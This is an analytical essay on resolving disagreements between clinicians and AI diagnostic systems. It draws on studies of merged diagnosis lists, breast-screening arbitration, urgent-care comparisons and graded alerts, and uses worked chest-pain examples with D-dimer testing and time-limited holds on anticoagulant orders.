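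| Diagnosis | From the clinician | From the AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome | 1/2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Acid reflux | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
| Aortic dissection | – | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A correct answer raised the weight of the physician or model that gave it, and raised it more when the others were wrong. In a pair scored on whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, each member started with a weight of 1 and gained 0.5 for being right only when the other was wrong. All the physicians shared one weight because many had worked on only a few cases.

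A list merged from one physician's and one model's was more accurate than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved the result a little. The five models' merged list did better than 85% of the physicians, and adding physicians' lists improved it further.

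Less accurate physicians could improve the result because they made different mistakes from the model. The most accurate model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a physician listed it in about 30% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the model listed it in about half of those. These figures imply roughly the following split of all cases.

| | Physician listed the diagnosis | Physician missed it |
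|---|---|---|
| **Model listed it** | 41% | 25% |
| **Model missed it** | 10% | 24% |

Relying on the model alone would lose the 10% of cases in which only the physician had the correct diagnosis. Merging the two lists can't recover all of these cases, because the formula can't determine which of the two is right in a particular case. Merging works on average because there are many possible wrong diagnoses, and when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same one first. Points for wrong diagnoses were therefore spread across the merged list, while correct diagnoses received points from both.

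The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. A physician is therefore a better check on a language model than a second model is, even if the second model is more accurate.

It is hard to judge how large the benefit would be in a hospital today. Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper limit, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and leave out common, straightforward ones. The models are also old, and newer ones will miss fewer diagnoses. The share of diagnoses that only a physician can supply may therefore have shrunk, as it had in the orthopaedic study where Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case right that most of the physicians got right.

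### Why a merged list is not yet a decision

In the chest-pain case, the clinician and the AI system rank the four diagnoses in the same order, so merging their lists by rank leaves the order unchanged. This hides the fivefold difference between their estimates for dissection, as the list measures of disagreement also do. Rank-based merging works well for building a list of conditions to consider, but it discards the estimates needed to decide what to do about them.

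Zöller and colleagues didn't study the treatments that would follow from the merged diagnoses. They merged stored answers by calculation, and no physician saw a merged list and acted on it. A clinician who saw one would have to decide how far to trust it, and might reject a correct entry or accept a wrong one, as the physicians in the trials did.

A combined probability is easier to act on because the software can compare it with a threshold. But a combined figure of 3.0% could come from two assessors who both said 3%, or from one who said 1% and one who said 5%. In the second case, a question about the pain might resolve the disagreement in a minute, but a clinician who sees only the average has no reason to ask it. The synthesis view should therefore show the two original estimates beside the combined figure.

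Averaging also cannot settle a disagreement about values. If the patient has kidney disease and the clinician's testing threshold is 6.4%, a combined probability of 3.0% is below the clinician's threshold, which supports giving the anticoagulant, but above the AI system's, which supports scanning. Averaging the two thresholds would give 4.2%, which neither of them used and no one has asked the patient about.

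## Adjudication by another clinician or a panel

Suppose the chest-pain clinician has asked about the pain again and rechecked the record, and still puts aortic dissection at 1%, while the AI system's estimate stays at 5%. The clinician would give the anticoagulant now, but the AI system's estimate supports scanning the aorta first. The clinician could ask for adjudication, which is a decision by someone other than the two parties, such as a senior colleague or a panel of specialists.

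Most of the evidence comes from image reading, especially breast screening. The British breast screening programme already uses adjudication, which it calls arbitration, when two human readers disagree. One study used real urgent-care visits. None of these studies tested adjudication just before an emergency drug order, so applying their results to the chest-pain case involves some guesswork.

### Who should prevail

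An adjudicator is needed only if neither the clinician nor the AI system should automatically prevail. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reviews three positions on whether either should.

Some philosophers think the clinician should usually defer to the AI system. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a practitioner who takes knowledge seriously will align her verdict with a superior system's. They worry that this would violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They suggest that deferring would be reasonable, since the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

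Grote and Berens's argument is strongest when both parties have the same evidence, such as the same photograph. It is much weaker when the clinician has also pressed on the patient's ribs and found the sore spot.

The opposite position gives the clinician the last word. The EU's AI Act, guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association's principles all want people to be able to override an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues object that such texts don't say when overriding is justified, so a clinician who simply dislikes machines may overrule a reliable one. This seems right, but it isn't an objection to the authority itself. Somebody has to sign the order, and that person still needs a good way of deciding. (Who is liable afterwards is a separate question.)

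Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". If the AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial one, another physician must give a second opinion. As Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reconstruct the argument, it has three premises:

- A physician who disagrees with a second opinion owes a justification that a physician who agrees with it does not.
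- Two physicians can work out that justification by exchanging reasons.
- An AI system can't take part in the exchange, because nobody can see how it reached its answer.

The last premise holds only in a weaker form for language models. They can produce reasons on request, but those reasons may have played no part in producing the answer.

Jongsma and Sand dispute the first premise. Two assessors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a physician who treats the AI system's output as confirmation should be able to explain why it counts as confirmation. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, Kempt and Nagel's rule would require another physician for every patient, and the AI system would save no time. Jongsma and Sand think this may be a reason to reject the rule.

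I think they are right that agreement needs some justification, but wrong to treat it the same as disagreement. Agreement between independent assessments is evidence for the shared diagnosis. In the earlier hypothetical example, it raised the probability of a coronary syndrome from 60% to 82%. A hospital with few adjudicators should therefore spend most of their time on disagreements and a little on agreements.

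### Letting the kind of disagreement decide

Pozzi and colleagues think all three positions are too simple, and use an invented case to show why. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small embolism in a minor artery of the lung. PE-TER, a hypothetical AI system with a good record, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no anticoagulant and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't settle the matter, because small clots may not always need treatment.

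Deferring to PE-TER would mean ignoring what Dr. Parker has learned at the bedside, that the patient looks stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Simply overruling PE-TER would mean disregarding a useful warning, which might have led Dr. Parker to prescribe a short course of anticoagulants instead of none. A second physician might take too long to reach, or might recommend yet another treatment.

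Pozzi and colleagues suggest instead identifying the kind of disagreement. PE-TER and Dr. Parker may have different evidence, since PE-TER has the scan and Dr. Parker has also seen the patient. They may weigh the same evidence differently, such as how much an old bleed matters. Or they may differ over values. Both recommendations could even be cautious, with PE-TER's meant to prevent a worse embolism and Dr. Parker's meant to prevent a bleed.

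This is persuasive, and it fits the chest-pain case. The patient can settle a dispute over the triage line or how bad kidney damage would be, so an adjudicator is most useful for the remaining disagreements, which are mainly about how much weight to give the evidence.

Two parts of the argument are weaker. The worry about delay doesn't quite fit the example, because Dr. Parker plans to wait and watch, so a five-minute phone call would do little harm. And the short course of anticoagulant is attractive only if it suits this patient better than both original plans. A compromise between the two plans can also be too weak to help but still strong enough to cause a bleed.

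Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have one standard protocol for every disagreement between a clinician and an AI system. But the first step of a protocol can be to identify the kind of disagreement. Without any protocol, a tired clinician working at night will probably overrule the AI system.

### What arbitrators did with the AI's warnings

The largest test of adjudication is reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). In British screening, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The study took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI tool made by Google, which employs several of the paper's authors. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated the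 cases, both for the original two readers and for the first reader and the AI tool. They made 8,732 arbitration decisions, none of which affected the women's care.

The researchers had 39 months of follow-up data on the women, so they could count cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening and cancers found at that screening, three years later. The table shows the share of each group that the readers recalled before and after arbitration. A woman counts as recalled before arbitration if at least one of the two readers wanted to recall her.

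| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer whom readers wrongly recalled | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

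(The 100% is true by definition, because these are the cancers that the original readers found.)

Overall, a human paired with the AI tool did about as well as two humans. Before arbitration, adding the AI tool had more than doubled the share of later cancers flagged, but arbitration removed almost all of that advantage.

Arbitrators rejected the AI tool's correct warnings for 93 cancers. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening. Based on the paper's percentages, the AI tool had flagged about 105 of the cancers found after the original screening, so the arbitrators rejected roughly 76% of those correct warnings. They also rejected 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124), so for these hard-to-see cancers they were no better than chance at telling correct warnings from false alarms.

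Some of these rejections were reasonable. In 36 of the 84 rejected cancers whose position the researchers knew, the AI tool had marked entirely the wrong place. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot is right to reject it, even if a cancer is growing elsewhere in the breast. In another 24, the AI tool had marked the cancer and nothing else, and those rejections are harder to excuse. Earlier mammograms, which arbitrators often had and the AI tool didn't use, may have contributed, because a shadow that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless.

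The arbitrators also spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for every cancer they rejected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an unnecessary recall is compared with a later diagnosis, which is again a value judgment.

This matters for Kempt and Nagel's rule because a second human who looks at the same image will often miss what the first one missed, and the vote will then be two to one against the AI system. In the chest-pain case, by contrast, a senior physician can gather more evidence by asking about the pain, feeling the pulses in both arms and ordering a scan, any of which could show who is right.

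Adding an AI reader also makes more work for arbitrators. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other centre, which arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that an AI second reader would reduce reading time by 32.1% and increase arbitration readings by 60.3%.

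### Disagreements in real urgent-care visits

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system's advice with physicians' final decisions in 461 real visits to an American virtual clinic, and had experts review 284 of them. The visits were mostly for coughs, sore throats and urinary infections. Patients first answered about 25 questions from software made by K Health, a technology company. The software, which combines several machine-learning models with rules from guidelines, proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video.

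The software and the physician agreed in 262 visits (56.8%). Even a different dose or one extra test counted as a disagreement, so they differed on the diagnosis itself in fewer than 43.2% of visits.

Two experts independently reviewed each of the 199 discordant visits and a random 85 of the concordant ones. They rated both plans as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

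| Rating | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The experts rated the software's plan higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's higher in 11.3%. If concordant visits nearly always got equal ratings, as one would expect, the experts preferred the software's plan in about half of the discordant visits and the physician's in about a quarter. Among the 111 discordant visits with different ratings and at least one poor plan, the software's plan was rated higher in 71 and the physician's in 40.

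The reasons for lost points are more useful than the totals. Physicians lost points for skipping tests, departing from guidelines and failing to send patients for an in-person examination. The software lost points for sending people to the emergency department unnecessarily and for missing what the patient said later. Some patients told the physician something different from what they had typed. An adjudicator could therefore first check whether the patient's story had changed, and then check the guideline.

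The physicians had to scroll down to see the software's advice, and the researchers have no record of who did. A discordant visit could therefore mean that a physician considered the advice and rejected it, or never read it. Some of the agreement may also come from physicians copying the advice. The study compares the physicians' plans with the software's, but it can't show how well physicians handle a disagreement they know about.

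Another reason for caution is that the experts knew which plan was the software's, because the two came in different formats. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. The sample left out 133 visits in which the software withheld its advice because it could not determine whether the patient needed emergency care, and a physician's judgement probably matters most in those visits.

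The experts also often disagreed with each other, mostly about visits where the physician and the AI system had disagreed. When the experts' ratings of either plan were more than one level apart, a third expert joined them for a discussion. This happened in 114 of the 199 discordant visits (57%), compared with 2 of the 85 concordant ones.

### What a review of disagreements cannot find

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), the adjudicators reviewed only disagreements. NHS pathologists in Wales reported 848 stomach biopsies without AI help, and an AI system then read the same slides. If it agreed with the pathologist, the researchers accepted the diagnosis as correct. If it didn't, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case, knowing the AI system's findings, and ordered extra laboratory tests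 where necessary.

This found eight lesions that the first pathologist had missed. Seven were patches of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can lead to cancer. The eighth was a cancer that the pathologist had signed off as a benign ulcer. A special stain confirmed the cancer, so this success came from new evidence as well as a second look.

The headline accuracy figures are much less convincing. Aslam and colleagues, several of whom work for the system's maker, report that the system detected all 40 cancers. But the pathologists had already found 39 of these, and the other is the one that the AI system caught. If both had missed a cancer, nobody would have looked again, and the patient would have appeared in the results as correctly cleared.

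We can estimate the number of shared errors if we assume that the two parties' misses are independent:

missed by both ≈ (found only by the AI × found only by the pathologist) / found by both

For metaplasia, the AI system alone found 7 cases, the pathologists alone found 5, and both found 86. The estimated number of cases missed by both is therefore 7 × 5 / 86, or about 0.4. This is reassuring only if the AI system and the pathologists miss cases independently, and they probably don't, because a tiny patch at the edge of a slide is hard for either to see.

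Adjudicators can detect shared errors if they also receive a random sample of agreements. Suppose a hospital compares assessments for 1,000 patients and finds 100 disagreements and 900 agreements. A panel reviews all 100 disagreements and a random 90 of the agreements, and finds that the clinician and the AI system were both wrong in two of those 90. Each sampled agreement represents ten patients, so the best estimate is 20 shared errors among the 900. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to about 70, but the estimate is still far better than reporting none.

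Zeltzer and colleagues sampled agreements in this way. The relevant parts of their results add up to about 5% of visits in which both plans were inadequate or potentially harmful. Sampling answers Jongsma and Sand's worry about efficiency fairly well, because a hospital can check whether it can trust agreement without calling a second physician for every patient.

A panel that rereads the same notes may repeat the shared error, so the patient's outcome is a better check than another opinion. Warren and colleagues could count the rejected cancers only because they had years of follow-up. A condition as rare as dissection might not appear even in a large random sample of cases where the clinician and the AI system agreed. The hospital should therefore also look up every chest-pain patient who died or came back within a month, whether or not the two had agreed.

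### A second model as adjudicator

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on the Human Diagnosis Project's written cases, so a second model used to settle a disagreement may repeat the first one's error. Its advantages are that it is always available, costs little and answers in seconds.

In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement between two models indicates a correct answer. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, the same 234 chest X-rays. GPT-4 was right in 62.8% of cases and Claude in 76.9%. The models agreed in 170 cases and were both wrong in 38 of those (22.4%). If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 20 of the 234 cases.

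The paper treats agreement as a robust sign of a correct answer, but Claude was right almost as often when GPT-4 disagreed with it (48 of 64 cases, or 75%) as when GPT-4 agreed (77.6%). Someone who already had Claude's answer would have learned almost nothing from GPT-4's. Neither model was good at the task, since answering "negative" every time would have been right in 196 of the 234 cases (84%).

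Siam and colleagues also report that when the models had clinical notes too, they were right in 91.3% of the cases where they agreed. This figure deserves little weight because the researchers generated the notes from the correct answers, so the models could find the answers in them. The counts also conflict, because the paper reports that both models were right in 42 of the 50 cases but that Claude was right in only 38.

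Newer models would be more accurate, but that wouldn't make their remaining errors independent. If the chest-pain AI system has given "abrupt tearing pain" too much weight, a second model that learned from similar textbooks will probably do the same. Its agreement would look like an impartial ruling but would mostly repeat the first opinion.

A second model is more useful for deciding which cases a person should see, which is all Siam and colleagues' system did with disagreements. A physician who can see the patient in person is a better choice for resolving the disagreements.

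### Setting up the procedure

The studies arranged adjudication in different ways, and the table adds two more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study, kept both human readers and added the AI as a third. Yin, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning model integrating electronic medical records and CT images*, recommend a procedure for disagreements over suspected gallbladder cancer but haven't tested it.

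| Study | What sends a case to adjudication | Who adjudicates |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, one centre | The two readers disagree | Two readers together |
| Warren and colleagues, other centre | Either reader wants a recall | Two readers together |
| *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* | Either human finds the image suspicious, or the AI gives a risk score of 10 | Two readers and the programme director |
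| Zeltzer and colleagues | Any difference in the plan, plus a sample of agreements | Two physicians, and a third if their ratings are far apart |
| Aslam and colleagues | The AI and the pathologist disagree | At least two expert pathologists |
| Yin and colleagues | A disagreement survives two rounds of checking | Radiologists, surgeons and pathologists |

A sensible trigger for adjudication is a disagreement that would change what is done next and that remains after the clinician has checked the disputed facts. Adjudicating every alarm would take a lot of expert time. In Zeltzer and colleagues' study, each expert spent about 20 minutes on a case. If an emergency department saw 40 people with chest pain a day and 18% of them set off the alarm, as in the earlier invented figures, two adjudicators working at that pace would need almost five hours a day between them.

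Yin and colleagues' procedure is similar. The clinician first checks what influenced the model and whether it outlined the gallbladder correctly. They may then correct the outline or add information and run the model again. The case goes to the specialists only if the clinician and the model still disagree. This is a good order because the easier checks come first. But a clinician might keep adjusting the input until the model agrees with them, so the adjudicators should also see the model's first answer.

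The adjudicator should know the disputed condition well and should not depend on the clinician for a job reference. For the chest-pain patient, this might be a senior emergency physician or a cardiologist on call. The adjudicator must also be free to reject both leading diagnoses, since the right answer could be an embolism that neither the clinician nor the AI ranked first. Warren and colleagues suggest telling adjudicators how their cases turned out, which would help them learn when to trust the AI tool.

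An adjudicator who knows that one opinion came from an AI system may trust it too much or too little. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, either a human or an AI system, and were told which in a random half of cases. When the first reader was the AI system, they corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't.

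That seems to favour telling radiologists the source of each mark, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked. The paper's totals suggest that they never dismissed a cancer that a human had correctly marked. Knowing the source may make people more suspicious of the AI system, which helps them reject its errors but also makes them more likely to dismiss its correct marks. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the balance between these effects could be different in practice.

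It seems best to hide the source of each assessment at first and reveal it later. The adjudicator reads the record, writes down a probability of dissection, and then sees the two assessments in the same format, labeled "A" and "B". The software then shows which is which. The adjudicator needs to know this because the clinician has seen the patient and the AI system hasn't.

Panel members should commit to a view before they talk, for the same reason the clinician and the AI system should. Zeltzer and colleagues' experts rated each case alone and met only if their ratings were far apart. In the third-reader study, the readers also finished their own readings before the meeting where they saw the AI software's result. Discussion is worthwhile after that, since one member may have noticed something the others missed. The clinician should be available to answer questions about the patient but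 shouldn't argue the case first, because the AI system can't respond on equal terms.

**How long it may take.** A suspected tumour can usually wait a few days for a panel, but the chest-pain patient can't. At a death rate of 1% an hour, a ten-minute delay adds about 0.17 percentage points to the risk of death for someone with an untreated type A dissection. It also delays anticoagulation for the much larger number of patients who need it. A limit of ten minutes and one phone call seems reasonable here. The hospital should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, and the safer default is usually the step that is easier to undo.

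When their panel split, Zeltzer and colleagues sought consensus but did not force it, and they averaged the ratings that still differed. Averaging works for a study, but treating a patient requires a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give a drug now. Deciding by majority vote can lead to serious errors.

Suppose three adjudicators put the probability of dissection at 1%, 1.5% and 8%. The testing threshold is 1.9%, so two of the three would give the anticoagulant without a scan. But their average estimate is 3.5%, well above the threshold. With the values used earlier, scanning first loses 0.46 if the first adjudicator is right and 0.21 if the second is, but gains 2.98 if the third is. If all three are equally credible, scanning first is better by 0.77 on average. A majority vote doesn't account for how much more is at stake if the third adjudicator is right.

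Before using either rule, the others should ask the third adjudicator what the 8% is based on. If it is based on a finding, such as a weak pulse in the left arm, someone can check it. If it is based only on a different reading of the same notes, a fourth physician is unlikely to settle the disagreement, but the scan probably will.

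## Further testing and holding the action

Scanning the aorta would show whether the chest-pain patient has a dissection, but if the chance is 1%, as the clinician estimates, the scan isn't worth its burden. Ordering it to settle the disagreement would mean adopting the AI system's view. A less burdensome test may lead the clinician and the AI system to agree on the next step, though the clinician might have to hold the anticoagulant until the result is back. The numbers for this patient are invented, but much of the evidence on interrupting clinicians comes from real patient care, in Kenyan clinics and German breast screening.

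### A test that settles the action

A test settles which action to take if every possible result would put both parties' probabilities on the same side of the threshold. One candidate is D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots, which usually rise when the aorta tears. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.60. A positive result then multiplies the odds of dissection by 2.4, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.05.

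| Probability of dissection | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| After a negative result | 0.05% | 0.26% |

The testing threshold for the scan is 1.9%. The clinician's and the AI system's probabilities would both support scanning after a positive result and giving the anticoagulant after a negative one. The AI system's odds would still be 5.2 times the clinician's, because the result multiplies both by the same factor.

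The software can check in advance whether a test will do this:

likelihood ratio of a positive result > threshold odds / lower party's odds = 0.0197 / 0.0101 = 1.95

likelihood ratio of a negative result < threshold odds / higher party's odds = 0.0197 / 0.0526 = 0.37

D-dimer meets the first condition by a modest margin and the second easily. If the clinician's initial estimate had been 0.5%, a positive result would have raised it only to 1.2%, and the disagreement would have remained.

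For some tests, only a positive or only a negative result settles whether to act. The Aortic Dissection Detection Risk Score gives one point for a high-risk condition such as Marfan syndrome, one for abrupt, severe or tearing pain, and one for a high-risk examination finding such as unequal pulses or shock. *Diagnostic accuracy of the aortic dissection detection risk score* (Ren, Essat and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies. The table applies the pooled averages to patients whose estimated probability of dissection before scoring is 1% or 5%.

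| Test | If positive | If negative | Settles the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer, as assumed above | 2.4% and 11.3% | 0.05% and 0.26% | Yes |
| Risk score above 1 | 3.9% and 17.6% | 0.6% and 3.2% | Only if positive |
| Risk score above 0 | 1.4% and 7.1% | 0.2% and 0.8% | Only if negative |

(These figures apply only if neither party has already used the findings in the score. Here the AI system has used the tearing pain, so adding the score would count that pain twice.)

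A D-dimer test can also settle some disagreements over values. Suppose both parties accept a probability of 5%, but the clinician's threshold is 6.4% because of the patient's kidney disease. A positive result raises the probability above both parties' thresholds, and a negative result lowers it below both.

A test can also create a disagreement. In the clinic without a scanner, where the threshold for managing the pain as a dissection was 9.1%, both parties would have given the anticoagulant before the test. After a positive D-dimer, the AI system's probability of dissection is 11.3%, which is above that threshold, while the clinician's is 2.4%, which is below it. Before ordering the test, a clinician there should know what to do if the result is positive, perhaps transfer the patient to a hospital with a scanner.

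A test may not be worth doing even if its result would decide the action. The next table uses the earlier values for benefit, harm and the scan's burden, and compares each option with giving the anticoagulant as planned. It leaves out the wait for the blood test.

| Probability of dissection | Scan at once | D-dimer, then scan if positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.46 | +0.09 |
| 3% | +0.52 | +1.03 |
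| 5% | +1.51 | +1.98 |

Testing D-dimer first is the best option in every row because it spares more than half of patients the scan and misses few dissections. For the clinician, though, it is barely better than going ahead, and any appreciable wait could cancel the advantage.

### How accurate D-dimer really is

The assumed accuracy is close to published figures. *A Narrative Review of Biomarkers and Imaging* cites a study of 220 patients in which D-dimer had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59% within 24 hours of presentation. The best overall estimate comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy of D-Dimer for Acute Aortic Syndromes* (Essat, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 18 studies with 7,978 participants and found an average sensitivity of 96.5% and an average specificity of 56.2%. Acute aortic syndrome includes dissection and two related conditions, bleeding within the aortic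 wall and an ulcer that penetrates it.

With those averages, a positive result multiplies the odds by 2.21 and raises the clinician's estimate to 2.2%, still above the threshold. But the plausible range for the multiplier is 1.88 to 2.65, and at 1.88 the estimate reaches only 1.86%, just below the threshold. Specificity also ranged from 33% to 86% across the studies. At a hospital where it is below about 51%, the clinician and the AI system would still disagree after a positive D-dimer.

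The test may suit the chest-pain patient poorly for another reason. *The Role of Biomarkers and Clinical Prediction Tools* notes that heart attacks and pulmonary embolism also raise D-dimer. These are the patient's most likely serious diagnoses, so a false positive is more likely than the average specificity suggests.

A negative result is more dependable. In *D-dimer as a Rule-Out for Aortic Dissection*, a study of US records, D-dimer was above the usual cut-off in 93.0% of 1,319 patients with a dissection. Even with that lower sensitivity, a negative result would reduce the AI system's 5% estimate to about 0.7%. But the test does miss some patients. *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, an Australian study, describes one with a low risk score and a negative D-dimer whose bedside ultrasound showed the torn flap of the aorta.

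A negative D-dimer is much less reassuring when the risk score is high. *Acute Lung Injury in aortic dissection* cites a study of 1,850 patients in which about one in 300 people with a negative D-dimer and a score of 0 or 1 had an acute aortic syndrome. Among those with a negative D-dimer and a higher score, the rate was one in 22 (4.5%), well above the threshold for scanning. The 58-year-old scores one point if the tearing pain is real. If the grey, sweating look turns out to be shock, that adds a second point, and the clinician should skip the D-dimer and scan.

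Guidelines differ on who should have the test. Canadian guidelines recommend it for patients at intermediate risk, and European ones for patients at low risk. Ren and colleagues report that the American guideline includes a possible role for it in low-risk patients, but Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024), in *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, say that the American guideline gives it no role. A hospital should therefore check the guideline itself before building the test into its software.

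### Letting an AI system choose the test

AI systems can also propose tests. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, chooses the next question or test while tracking cost. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), a peer-reviewed study found MAI-DxO more accurate than generalist physicians on two sets of cases, with lower estimated testing costs. The study used simulations, so no patient waited for a result or underwent a scan.

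This is encouraging for anyone worried that AI will order more tests. But finding a diagnosis at low cost is a different goal from settling a disagreement. The cheapest approach might start with a blood test for heart damage, since coronary syndrome is the most likely cause. That result might barely change either party's estimate for dissection. Such a system could reasonably suggest several tests, and ordinary software could then apply the two likelihood-ratio conditions to each.

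### When to hold the anticoagulant

A hold is a pause that keeps an action from going ahead until a stated condition is met, such as the return of a blood result. It makes sense when

probability of the condition × loss avoided > cost of delay

Suppose a patient with a dissection loses 40, on the scale used earlier, if someone gives the anticoagulant before checking for the tear. This is a little below the full benefit of 50 because the check might miss the tear. An hour's delay loses the average chest-pain patient 0.6, since most would benefit from the drug. The break-even probability of dissection is therefore 0.6 / 40, or 1.5%. Holding the drug avoids an average loss of 0.4 by the clinician's estimate, so the clinician would proceed, but 2.0 by the AI system's estimate, which supports a pause.

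So the two parties now disagree about the hold as well. Proceeding when the AI system is right loses 1.4, seven times the 0.2 lost by pausing when the clinician is right. Pausing is therefore the better choice if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the AI system's figure is the better one. It seems reasonable, then, to let either party's estimate start a short hold.

The length of the hold can determine whether the clinician and the AI system agree to it. If the harm from delay builds up steadily, it is 0.01 a minute. At that rate, the clinician's 0.4 justifies waiting up to 40 minutes, and the AI system's 2.0 justifies up to 200. Both would accept a half-hour hold, but only the AI system would accept an hour.

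Holding the action is only worthwhile if somebody uses the time to check something, and the rule doesn't include the burden of the check. Asking the patient about the pain again adds almost no burden. A D-dimer can lead to an unnecessary scan, which is why its advantage at 1% was only 0.09, equivalent to nine minutes of waiting. At a compromise estimate of 3%, a D-dimer is better than scanning at once only if the result arrives within about 50 minutes. Thokala and colleagues also warn that waiting several hours for a D-dimer could harm patients by delaying the diagnosis. If the laboratory is that slow, the clinician should skip the D-dimer and choose between the scan and the drug.

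The same break-even rule covers emergencies and actions that are easy to undo. If the patient's blood pressure is collapsing and an embolism looks likely, the harm from an hour's delay might be 6 instead of 0.6. The break-even probability then rises to 15%, and neither party would hold the drug. If an action is easy to undo, holding it avoids little harm and the break-even probability is again high, so there is rarely a good reason to hold a routine blood test or an extra night of observation. There is more reason to hold a discharge, because another half-hour in the department does a stable patient little harm, and sending home someone with a dissection could be fatal.

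Every hold needs a condition for ending it and a time limit, for example "until the D-dimer is back, or 40 minutes, whichever comes first". Without the limit, a lost blood sample could indefinitely delay treatment for a patient having a heart attack. When time runs out, the software should prompt the clinician to decide, rather than cancel the order or let it go through unnoticed.

The responsible clinician should be able to release the hold at any point, because the patient may get worse in ways that the software can't detect. A negative D-dimer can release it automatically if the clinician and the AI system agreed to that beforehand. Release should be based on new information about the patient. The AI system dropping its objection after an argument is not a good reason, since many models give way too easily.

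### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a system that interrupts clinicians during real visits. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, with or without changing the plan.

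Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the alerts in early 2025. For the other half, the system ran without showing its alerts. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

| Type of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
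|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

These are worthwhile gains in ordinary care, though many errors remained. Patients did not detectably benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyze it. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error.

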